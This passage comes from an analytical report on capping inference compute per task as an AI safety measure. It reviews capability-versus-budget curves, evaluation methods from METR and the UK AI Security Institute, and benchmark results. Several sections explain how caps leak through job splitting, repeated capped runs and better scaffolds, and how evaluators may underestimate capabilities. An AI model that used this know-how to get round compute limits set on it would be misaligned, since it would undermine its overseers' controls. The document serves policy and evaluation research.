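A per-task cap also depends on what counts as one task. Ord estimates the compute used to run a model as d × N × I, where d is the number of times someone runs it, N is its number of parameters and I is the number of tokens per run. A cap on each run limits only I. Under a cap of 64,000 tokens per run, a job split into 1,000 runs can use up to 64 million tokens. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call, but notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls on a single task.

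Whether splitting helps depends on the job. The one-in-a-million task described earlier would need about 43,000 capped runs for an even chance of success. The lists of rearrangements that He and colleagues used are much easier to split, because ten runs can each work through 100 rearrangements and an eleventh can combine the results. A job in which each step depends on the one before is harder to split, because the runs must happen in order and each must pass its results to the next. Aguirre's counting rule would add all these runs together, while a per-run cap would limit each one separately.

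## The view that a cap holds only for a system that has been measured

Every leak described so far changes the model, the scaffold, or the number of runs that go into one job, while the cap stays the same. So the claim that two million tokens per task is a safe limit is neither right nor wrong until someone names the system. On the middle view, a cap supports a prediction only when combined with a measured capability curve, and the prediction applies only to the model, scaffold and kind of task used to measure the curve.

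### Putting the budget into the result

Brown, the OpenAI researcher whose ICML talk called for such curves, wants them to change safety policy as well as benchmarks. Developers publish preparedness frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and how they will respond if they find them. If a model's abilities depend on its budget, a threshold in such a framework means little unless the developer states the assumed budget. Brown proposes updating the frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use, including long reasoning, scaffolds and several agents working together.

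He also argues that measuring a model properly at high budgets costs too much. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes him pointing out that an accurate benchmark score can take dozens of queries on hundreds of problems. At $1 million of inference per query, 30 queries on each of 200 problems would cost $6 billion for a single model. In practice, therefore, the ceiling of a current model is unknown.

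Official documents mention inference compute, but loosely. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing with "appropriate" inference compute, which leaves the amount open. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that risk assessment should include the computing resources available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The code also requires testing that matches what potential misusers could do, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists adjusting test-time compute as one way to meet that requirement. A published figure would be more useful because outsiders could then check whether a product's cap falls within the range the developer tested.

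### Which number to take from a curve

In a July 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared ways of reducing a curve to one number. The curve s(x) is the score an agent reaches with expenditure x, which may be tokens, money or time. Three of the note's metrics are relevant to caps, and the invented systems A and B from the earlier table show how they differ.

Most evaluators report the score at a fixed number of tokens. At 4,000 tokens, system B leads system A by 65% to 40%. That comparison is enough if both scores level off early, but A's keeps rising and matches B's by 32,000 tokens.

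Another option is the score at the plateau, which is 70% for B. This score can't be computed for A, which has no plateau in the tested range.

The third metric is the fewest tokens a system needs to reach a fixed score. A needs 32,000 tokens to reach 70%, and B needs 16,000. The table has no figure for either system at 80%. A might reach it with another doubling of tokens, but B might never do so.

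Anyone setting a cap needs the third metric, because they must know the least compute that suffices for the result they want to prevent. The measured figure can only overestimate this minimum. If an evaluator needed 20 million tokens, someone with a better method may need fewer, so a sensible cap is some way below the measured figure.

METR also warns that the curve depends on what the agent knows about its budget. An agent pacing itself for 20 million tokens may do worse in its first two million than one that knew it had only two million. METR considers the size of this effect unclear. It could distort the curves in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which runs every task once at the largest budget, notes when each run first succeeded, and reads the results for smaller budgets off the same runs. An evaluator can avoid the problem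 by making separate runs at the proposed cap and telling the agent the limit.

### The minimum informative budget

When an agent fails at a small budget, either the task is beyond it or the run ended too soon. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a plan to tell these apart. The institute is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. If reach is still rising when the test ends, the institute treats the score as a lower bound.

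When a system fails a task at the cap, the result tells evaluators something about the capped system whatever happens at higher budgets. Evaluators still need to test higher budgets to learn how close the system is to being dangerous under the cap. If the cap is two million tokens and a system is harmless at that budget but dangerous at three million, a slightly better scaffold would be enough to make it dangerous under the cap.

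McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, offer a numerical test for whether a curve has flattened. With y(B) as the score at budget B, they calculate

growth at the limit = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth below one point weak. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling of the budget must add less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, one run is worth 0.2 points, so a curve counts as flat only if no more than one of the 500 runs first succeeded in the second half of the budget. That is strict, but it makes the verdict depend on one or two lucky runs.

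A curve can also be flat before it rises. No model the institute tested completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a computer network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks would have recorded zero at both 10 million and 20 million tokens, and the curve would have passed the flatness test.

Some plateaus come from the testing software. McFadyen and colleagues' set-up ended a run when a second model judged at least three consecutive answers to be the same in substance. On three of their benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way, with budget left over. The curve flattened because the agent kept repeating itself, and a scaffold that pushed it towards a different approach might have used the remaining tokens better.

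### A cap with a tenfold margin

Suppose an evaluator tests one model in one scaffold on 100 tasks that involve breaking into simulated company networks, and decides that solving half would be worrying. The scores are invented.

| Tokens per task | Tasks solved, % | Gain in efficiency that would allow this score under a 2-million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | – |
| 2 million | 4 | none |
| 4 million | 11 | 2 times |
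| 10 million | 30 | 5 times |
| 20 million | 50 | 10 times |

The model reaches the worrying score at 20 million tokens, so the evaluator sets the cap at 2 million. The tenfold margin covers any change that lets the same system use as little as a tenth of the tokens. If a user writes a scaffold that needs half as many tokens for the same work, the capped system performs as it did at 4 million and solves 11% of the tasks. The margin also allows for measurement error. If the 4% came from four successes in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

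The institute estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes a person an hour, so a cap with this margin, at 2 million tokens, would also stop a good deal of legitimate work.

The calculation does not carry over to a new model, and it may not hold for the old one after further training. It also does not carry over to other kinds of task, such as chemistry, which the table does not cover. A new scaffold invalidates it if the scaffold does more than save tokens, as one did on Kim and colleagues' question about the film *Blow Out*.

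Repeated runs can also defeat the cap, but the average score doesn't show whether they will. If a model that scores 4% on 100 tasks has a 4% chance on each, 17 separate runs give it an even chance of solving any given task. Each run stays under the cap, but together they use 34 million tokens, more than the 20 million that worried the evaluator. A score of 4% could also mean that the model always solves four of the tasks and never solves the other 96. Repeated runs would then add nothing, but anyone could already use the model to do those four tasks, and one of them may be the attack that matters.

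This is a good reason to report reach and reliability separately, as the institute now does. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if at least two independent runs solve it, and define reliability as the share of runs that succeed on such tasks.

### Extending the curve past the test

The example assumes that the evaluator could afford to test up to 20 million tokens per run. Five runs on each of 100 tasks would take up to 10 billion tokens, for one model in one scaffold. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that soaring compute costs are straining testers, and that some say they get far less time with models before release. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool the institute built that keeps an evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are stable. This makes testing cheaper, but it doesn't produce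 scores for budgets that nobody has run.

So evaluators will often have to guess how the curve continues. Suppose the evaluator had stopped at 4 million tokens, with scores of 1%, 4% and 11%. If every further doubling added 7 points, as the last one did, the model would reach 50% at about 190 million tokens, and a tenfold margin would put the cap at 19 million. In the full table, the model becomes worrying at almost exactly that point. The curve gets steeper after 4 million tokens, which eliminates the margin.

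Curves can also get flatter. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving over the whole range, but its gain in Elo per tenfold increase in tokens rose to a peak and then shrank. Elo is the chess rating, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Making independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from a batch ten times as large. Past a certain budget, the agents' single long runs gained less than this.

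An evaluator who extended the steep part of such a curve would overestimate what a single long run can do and set a stricter cap than necessary. Extending the flatter part is more dangerous, because the evaluator would underestimate what a user can do by splitting the same tokens into several runs and reliably picking the best result.

The institute is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but it says it is still an open question whether this can work. Until that question is answered, a performance curve is a much better guide to caps inside the tested range than to caps beyond it.

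### The evaluator's methods and the user's

A determined user may get more from the same tokens than the evaluator did. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks using several strategies at equal token budgets. With 1,000 tokens, a loop in which the model revised its code after feedback passed 57.8% of the tasks, while taking the best of several independent attempts passed 80.0%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop did better, passing 93.3% against 77.8%. Fifteen tasks is a small sample, but the gap at 1,000 tokens amounts to more than three of them. An evaluator who chose the loop for its score at 5,000 tokens, then used the loop's results to set a cap of 1,000, would have underestimated the model's pass rate by 22 percentage points.

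McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold and deliberately simple methods, leaving out techniques such as search guided by a verifier. They call their results a conservative lower bound. Google concedes in its framework that other actors may put far more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than Google puts into assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to put in much more effort than it does.

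OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound and applies safety margins. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because the company could not rule this out.

Evaluators can also overestimate what a system can do. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 answers per run and, in one condition, told it whether each was right. Someone attacking a computer system gets similar feedback by seeing whether the attack works. A user who can't check the answers would do worse than the curve suggests.

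Defenders of the middle view can reasonably reply that the margin covers better methods. But choosing its width then requires a forecast of how much other people will improve on the evaluator's work, and the curve doesn't provide one. The tenfold margin in the example was a round number chosen without such a forecast.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement depends on a few factual questions. One is whether performance levels off within budgets that people can afford, as Ruiloba Portilla concludes from public benchmark results, or keeps rising past them. Another is how far a better strategy can raise a model's score at a fixed budget. The others are how much inference a developer can replace with training, and how quickly new models reduce the compute needed for the same result.

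## How performance rises with budget

Over a wide middle range, each tenfold increase in inference compute tends to add a similar number of points to a model's measured score. Beyond that range, the gains shrink. The reason is easiest to see in repeated sampling, where a system runs the same model many times on the same problem, because a short calculation reproduces this pattern.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

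Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. The title alludes to the theorem that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever would eventually produce any given text. Similarly, a model that gives every possible answer a non-zero probability would reach full coverage with unlimited attempts. The practical question is how much coverage it reaches in a realistic number of attempts.

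The researchers used five sets of tasks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematical word problems, with GSM8K at school level and MATH harder. MiniF2F-MATH requires formal proofs in the Lean language, CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite requires fixes to real issues in software projects. On SWE-bench Lite, they stopped at 250 attempts to save money, since each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code.

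Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, rose smoothly on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined two stronger models. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But eight Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems with 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen less code in training.

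Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. For formal proofs and code, a proof checker or a set of tests identifies the correct attempt. The two sets of word problems have no such checker, so the researchers tried three common ways to choose an answer: a majority vote, the answer that a scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those ratings. All three stopped improving between about a hundred and several hundred attempts. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

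Voting stalls because, with enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong and a rarer one is correct. The scoring model could in principle have found the rare correct answers, but it was not good enough. When the researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers, over 90% were sound, so a better verifier would usually have sound reasoning to detect.

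An evaluator who relied on voting would therefore see a plateau near 41% and conclude that extra attempts don't help, but someone who could check the answers would get 98% from the same samples. The plateau comes from the method of choosing an answer, so a cap based on it would be far too generous for any task whose result is easy to check.

Checkers also make mistakes, and at least one wrong solution is more likely to pass a faulty test when a model makes thousands of attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, but their results were about the same after they removed those problems.

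### Why the score climbs slowly

The shape follows from the earlier formula for N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The table applies this formula to three invented tasks and averages the results, as a benchmark score does.

| Attempts | Task with p = 0.3 | Task with p = 0.01 | Task with p = 0.0001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.01% | 10.3% |
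| 100 | almost 100% | 63.4% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63.2% | 87.7% |

A million attempts would bring the average to almost exactly 100%. The three hundredfold increases therefore add about 45, 33 and 12 points.

The chance of success on each task rises quite abruptly. On the middle task, it goes from 10% at about 10 attempts to 90% at about 230, and any task with a small p needs the same 22-fold increase in attempts to go from 10% to 90%. The average rises slowly because the three tasks improve sharply at different budgets.

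N attempts are roughly enough to solve the tasks whose p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, is above 1/N. Ten times as many attempts lower that threshold by a factor of ten and add the tasks in between. If 12% of a benchmark's tasks have a p between 0.1 and 0.01, another 12% between 0.01 and 0.001, and so on, every tenfold increase in attempts adds 12 percentage points to the score. This gives a straight line when attempts are plotted on a logarithmic axis. The line flattens once the model has solved every task or the remaining tasks have a p of practically zero.

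So whether accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, overstated the pattern when it wrote of OpenAI's o1 that accuracy will rise logarithmically with compute as long as an outside verifier can recognise the answer. With a verifier, extra attempts don't lower accuracy, but if every task in a benchmark had a 1% chance of being solved on each attempt, accuracy would go from 1% to nearly 100% within a thousand attempts.

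A benchmark score may rise by only 12 points per tenfold increase in compute even if success on each task rises steeply around a different budget. The average is therefore a poor guide to how low a cap must be to prevent one particular task, such as breaking into a specific network.

Brown and colleagues also fitted a formula to the whole curve:

log(c) ≈ a × k^b

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are fitted constants, both negative when coverage rises with k. Fitting the curve to the two SWE-bench Lite results, 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250, gives a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. The curve then predicts 27% at five attempts. The measured figure was 29.6%, which is reasonably close for a curve fitted to only two points. Under the same formula, going from 25 to 250 attempts adds about 17 percentage points, and going on to 2,500 would add about 14.

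That last step is risky because, when b is negative, the formula always approaches 100% as the budget grows. It therefore cannot represent a benchmark on which some tasks are unsolvable at any budget. The fit was also poor in places, and worst on MiniF2F-MATH.

An evaluator cannot learn how a model would perform with more attempts from the samples already collected. The standard estimate takes N samples of a task, C of them correct, and computes the chance that a random k of them include a correct one, for any k up to N. A task with no successes in 10,000 samples therefore gets an estimate of zero for every k up to 10,000, although the model might solve it in 100,000.

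Brown and colleagues found that, for models of the same family on the same task set, curves of score against number of attempts (on a log scale) have about the same slope but are shifted sideways. This is what one would expect if a stronger model multiplies p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, by a similar factor for every task. The stronger model then needs fewer attempts to reach any given score, by a constant factor, and dividing the cap by that factor would restore the old limit.

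The pattern continues far beyond 10,000 attempts when a checker is available. METR cites figures for AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, which scored close to 0% with one attempt, over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. That is an average gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts.

Longer reasoning often produces a similar line, although a single run has no fixed p that N can multiply. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* models reasoning as a random path through a network of learned skills and derives that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, both for long chains of reasoning and for repeated sampling. The theory came after the observations, so the match is weak evidence for the model. A simpler explanation may be enough. If the amounts of reasoning that a benchmark's tasks need vary widely and are spread evenly on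 a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of solvable tasks.

### What a straight line costs

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord says he thinks many readers misread OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against compute. He points out that progress looks steady because the compute axis is logarithmic, but each further point of accuracy requires exponentially more compute.

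If a tenfold increase in the budget adds m points, each additional point requires multiplying the budget by 10^(1/m). When m is 10, each point requires a budget about 26% larger, so gaining 10 points takes ten times the original budget and gaining 30 points takes a thousand times.

Ord calls the need for exponentially more compute the signature of brute force, because it is what results from trying the same thing repeatedly. The results of Brown and colleagues, which do come from brute force, look just as straight as o1's chart between success rates of about 20% and 80%. The chart therefore cannot show whether o1's reasoning is any better than repeated guessing. Ord guessed that it is, because otherwise o1 probably wouldn't have taken so long to develop.

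A logarithmic axis also makes very different budgets look close together. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 scored up to 88%, compared with 32% for o1. But o3's low-compute setting used more than 10 times as much compute as o1, and its high-compute setting used more than 1,000 times as much. The high-compute setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would do the same work for $3. OpenAI had not published results for the two models at the same cost, so nobody outside the company could say how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from the larger budget. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark.

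When performance rises slowly with compute, gains take a lot of compute, and caps do little to reduce general performance. Ord doesn't discuss this effect on caps. If ten times the compute adds only 10 points, lowering the cap tenfold removes only 10 points. Bringing a model down from 60% to 20% would require lowering the cap 10,000-fold.

Ord lists three ways a better system could change the curve. It could shift the curve left, so that each score takes a constant factor less compute, make it level off at a higher score, or make it steeper. The curve became steeper for chess programs when they adopted alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. The compute they needed still grew exponentially with the number of moves they looked ahead, but with half the exponent, so they could search up to twice as deep with the same compute. On a METR chart of machine-learning research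 tasks that Ord reproduces, human experts' scores rise more steeply with time than those of any of the 2024 models.

If a new system's curve is only shifted left, it matches the old system's performance with a fixed fraction of the compute, and lowering the cap to that fraction of its old level cancels the gain. No single factor cancels a steeper curve, because the new system's advantage grows with the budget. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that newer models do gain more from additional compute than older ones, especially on harder tasks.

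### Tokens and human working time

Scores in percentage points are hard to translate into what a capped system can do. In July 2026, AISI used a more concrete measure, comparing token budgets with the time a skilled person needs for the same task. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed against the human time. The cyber results came from 11 leading models and the software results from 20.

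The two quantities rise together, roughly as a power law:

fewest tokens ≈ constant × (human time)^β

The fitted exponent β was between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens if β is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if β is 0.7. Because the plot uses the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, AISI suggests that this minimum reflects the work the task requires and not only wasted tokens.

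AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. These figures do not fit the exponent. A forty-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so if the one-minute task took 10,000 tokens and β were 1, the week-long task would take 24 million, or fewer if β were lower. Reaching billions would require a much steeper relationship.

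On the first reading, a cap of 100 million tokens would cover several weeks of human work, but on the second it would cover only a small part of one week. Individual cases fall in between. *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, which is at least 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work. In another test, in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

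Another reason to suspect that the fitted exponent is too low is that the plot can include only tasks that some agent solved. It leaves out long tasks that need a larger budget than anyone used, and including them would have raised the line at the long end.

The institute also estimated models' time horizons, the length of cyber task they complete 80% of the time, under different token caps. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the strongest models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the tokens therefore made the horizon six or seven times as long, a less than proportional increase.

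These figures come closest so far to showing what a model can do under a given compute cap, at least in two fields. AISI warns that individual tasks scatter widely around the trend, that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and that other fields may behave differently. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

### Bigger tasks and harder tasks

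A model may use more tokens because its task is bigger and would also take a person longer. Or it may use more tokens than before on a task that would take a person the same amount of time, to get a result it would otherwise miss. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that only the second should be called "inference scaling".

Greenblatt imagines a chart of budget against the length of task completed. Human work follows a straight line, since twice the pay buys twice the work. He expects a model to follow a similar line at first, with its cost staying a constant fraction of the human cost. Beyond some task length the model leaves the line, and each further gain costs an ever larger fraction of what a person would charge. Better models cost less along the line and stay on it for longer tasks. He invented the chart's numbers to illustrate what he expects.

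On the straight part of the curve, a cap limits task length predictably. At the rate of 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work from *The Last Ones*, a cap of 3 million tokens limits the model to tasks that take a person about two hours. If the true rate is a million, the limit is three hours, so a moderate error in the rate causes a moderate error in the limit. Some of this work also requires a minimum number of tokens, however capable the model is. Greenblatt notes that a model cannot deliver a software project in fewer tokens than a concise version of the code contains. At ten tokens a line, a program of 20,000 lines takes 200,000 tokens to write out.

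Once the budget is past the straight part of the performance curve, a cap mainly changes the model's chance of success. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a hard problem with 10 million tokens, split into independent attempts. With 1 million tokens it still has a 6.7% chance, because 1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 0.067. There may also be no minimum budget for solving a problem. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer could in principle take a single token. Two such problems that would take a person equally long can need very different budgets, so a cap doesn't correspond to a fixed number of hours of human work.

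The cap's effect is most predictable for long jobs made of many ordinary steps, but these jobs are often also the easiest to divide among several capped runs.

The measurements so far fit neither part of the chart neatly. In AISI's measurements, a twentyfold increase in tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long. On the straight part of the chart, it would have become twenty times as long. For tasks that scale poorly, Greenblatt suggests that eight times the compute might double the length, and at that rate a twentyfold increase would less than triple it. In METR's data, some models' horizons seem to rise much faster than proportionally at first, by eye as steeply as the fifth power of spending. Greenblatt suspects that this comes from the method, because METR took its low-budget results from runs it had cut short, which makes agents that finish late look worse than they are at small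 budgets.

### One open problem in mathematics

All the curves so far average over many tasks, but OpenAI has published one for a single important problem. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians long believed that this number could grow only slightly faster than n, as it does in arrangements based on a square grid. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

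According to OpenAI (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model produced the proof without a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. After mathematicians had checked the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of test-time compute and found that the success rate rises with compute. On the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, a researcher said that with a lot of time the model gets "almost 50% correct".

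Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, compared the curve with what independent attempts would give and found that longer reasoning scales better. A cap on reasoning would therefore lower performance more here than the sampling formula suggests. Under that formula, a model that succeeds 50% of the time would still succeed 6.7% of the time with a tenth of the compute and 0.7% of the time with a hundredth.

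The budget seems to have been small. OpenAI published a summary of the model's reasoning that runs to about 120 pages. Rybin assumed that the full text was 20 times as long, which would make it one to two million tokens and cost at most about $100. Even if that guess of 20 is several times too low, the result is a problem for caps based on human working time. By AISI's estimate, a million or two tokens is about an hour of skilled work, and this problem had stood for nearly 80 years. The proof depended on applying algebraic number theory to a question in elementary geometry. A model may need few tokens to make such a connection, even one that people had missed for decades.

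Noam Brown said on No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that people had also got the disproof out of GPT-5.5, which was already public. They asked it to list possible approaches and then told it to pursue one they already knew was promising. A general scaffold would have had to investigate every approach on the list, which Brown estimated would cost very roughly $1,000 to $100,000. On these rough figures, GPT-5.5 would have needed at least ten times the newer model's budget, and possibly a thousand times.

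OpenAI drew this curve only after the model had succeeded. The company had tried the model on a selection of Erdős's problems, and a similar chart for a problem it failed to solve would show zero at every budget tested. A chart for *The Last Ones* would also show zero at budgets below 30 million tokens.

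## Which kinds of task depend on inference compute

More inference compute lets models do much more on tasks such as geometry problems and simulated network attacks. Medical tasks seem to depend on it less, because on HealthBench every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. A general system handles all these kinds of task, so anyone setting a single cap for it needs to know how much the tasks differ in the compute they need, and why.

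### One method on seven benchmarks

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because each uses its own models, scaffold and stopping rules. McFadyen and colleagues removed many of these differences by running six models through one scaffold on five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

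The model could use a computer on three of the benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro of fixes to real software projects, and FrontierMath of very hard mathematics questions whose answers a program can check. The model had no tools on the other two. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, the model replies to medical conversations, and a second model grades the replies against checklists that doctors wrote. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because an agent allowed to answer repeatedly could find the right option by guessing.

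Each model attempted each task ten times, for about 24,000 runs in all, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. In five of the ten runs, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was right, or on its score for HealthBench. In the other five, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved". When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part so that the run could continue. The budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, so an agent uses up a million tokens much faster than a model that only reasons.

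The researchers also used hacking data that AISI had already collected. One set covers ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a small system to find a hidden string, with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other covers five models on *The Last Ones*, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published evaluations usually allow and the largest budget in the experiment. The last column is that gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

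| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

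The margins on the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains, probably in part because newer models gained more than older ones. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points, and newer models' training data may have included some of them. The contrast with HealthBench, where 625 times the usual budget added about a third of a point, is much more reliable.

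### Why the software gains look small

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small (1.3 and 0.3 points) because the usual budgets are already large, so they are not evidence that writing software needs little compute.

Published TerminalBench results use time limits, and published SWE-Bench Pro results use limits on the number of steps. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens using their own runs. The usual range was about 1 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, and the table starts from the top of each range. For TerminalBench, the top corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours, although the median task gets 15 minutes. Going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is an increase of only 37%. If the score kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, a little less than on FrontierMath.

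AISI's blog post on this research reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two accounts are consistent if much of the gain comes between 1 million tokens and the upper end of the usual range. The blog post's starting point of 1 million tokens is more useful for choosing a cap, because a cap is more likely to be 1 or 2 million tokens than 16 million.

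The post also reports a rise of about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, which the different starting points do not explain. The post names Humanity's Last Exam and counts its gain from 1 million to 5 million tokens. The paper counts from 64,000 to 5 million and still finds an average gain of only 11.9 points. The post's percentages are therefore probably relative increases. For example, a model that goes from 34% to 41.5% gains 7.5 points, which is 22% of its starting score.

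### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues also used the flatness test described earlier to check whether each curve was still rising at the largest budget. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. In the capture-the-flag data, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that about 8% of those challenges were solved only in runs with at least 10 million tokens.

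On HealthBench, all six curves had flattened by 16,000 tokens. SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results, but its curves were nearly flat somewhere between 16 million and 30 million tokens. These plateaus are about a thousandfold apart, so a single budget that is generous for one kind of task will be wasteful or restrictive for another.

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam fell in between. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, without feedback, five of the six models levelled off somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

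Both weak and capable models can also stop improving with more compute. On *The Last Ones*, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both stopped improving within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been too weak to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack's steps on average. Only Mythos Preview was dangerous, although more compute would have done little for either model.

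On HealthBench, where performance plateaus early, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers. The share of runs that reached a good score was 14.2 percentage points higher when counting the best answer instead of the first. Models got 90% of that gain within three answers, which takes few tokens. But they often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so the gain depends on someone picking out the best. Splitting the budget over several independent runs also raised scores, provided someone picked out the best answer.

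### Whether the model can check its work

AISI's explanation for these differences is that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in code, hacking and mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues similarly suspect that the field matters less than whether the task lets a model use compute to search, revise, use tools or verify an answer.

Extra attempts are more likely to help a model that can recognise wrong answers, because it can discard them and try again. Without that ability, extra attempts only produce more candidates. In Brown and colleagues' sampling experiments, a model scored about 41% on a mathematics benchmark when voting among thousands of its answers, although at least one of those answers was right on 98% of the problems.

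Comparing the runs with and without feedback gives a rough test of whether a model can check its own work. Telling a model whether its answer is right should add a lot if it cannot check its own work, and little if it can. The table shows how many points models gained between their first submission and their best result.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
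| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model had no tools to test an answer. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where it could run code, the differences were not statistically significant. On SWE-Bench Pro, the benefit was small but statistically significant, perhaps because agents do not always run the tests that decide the score.

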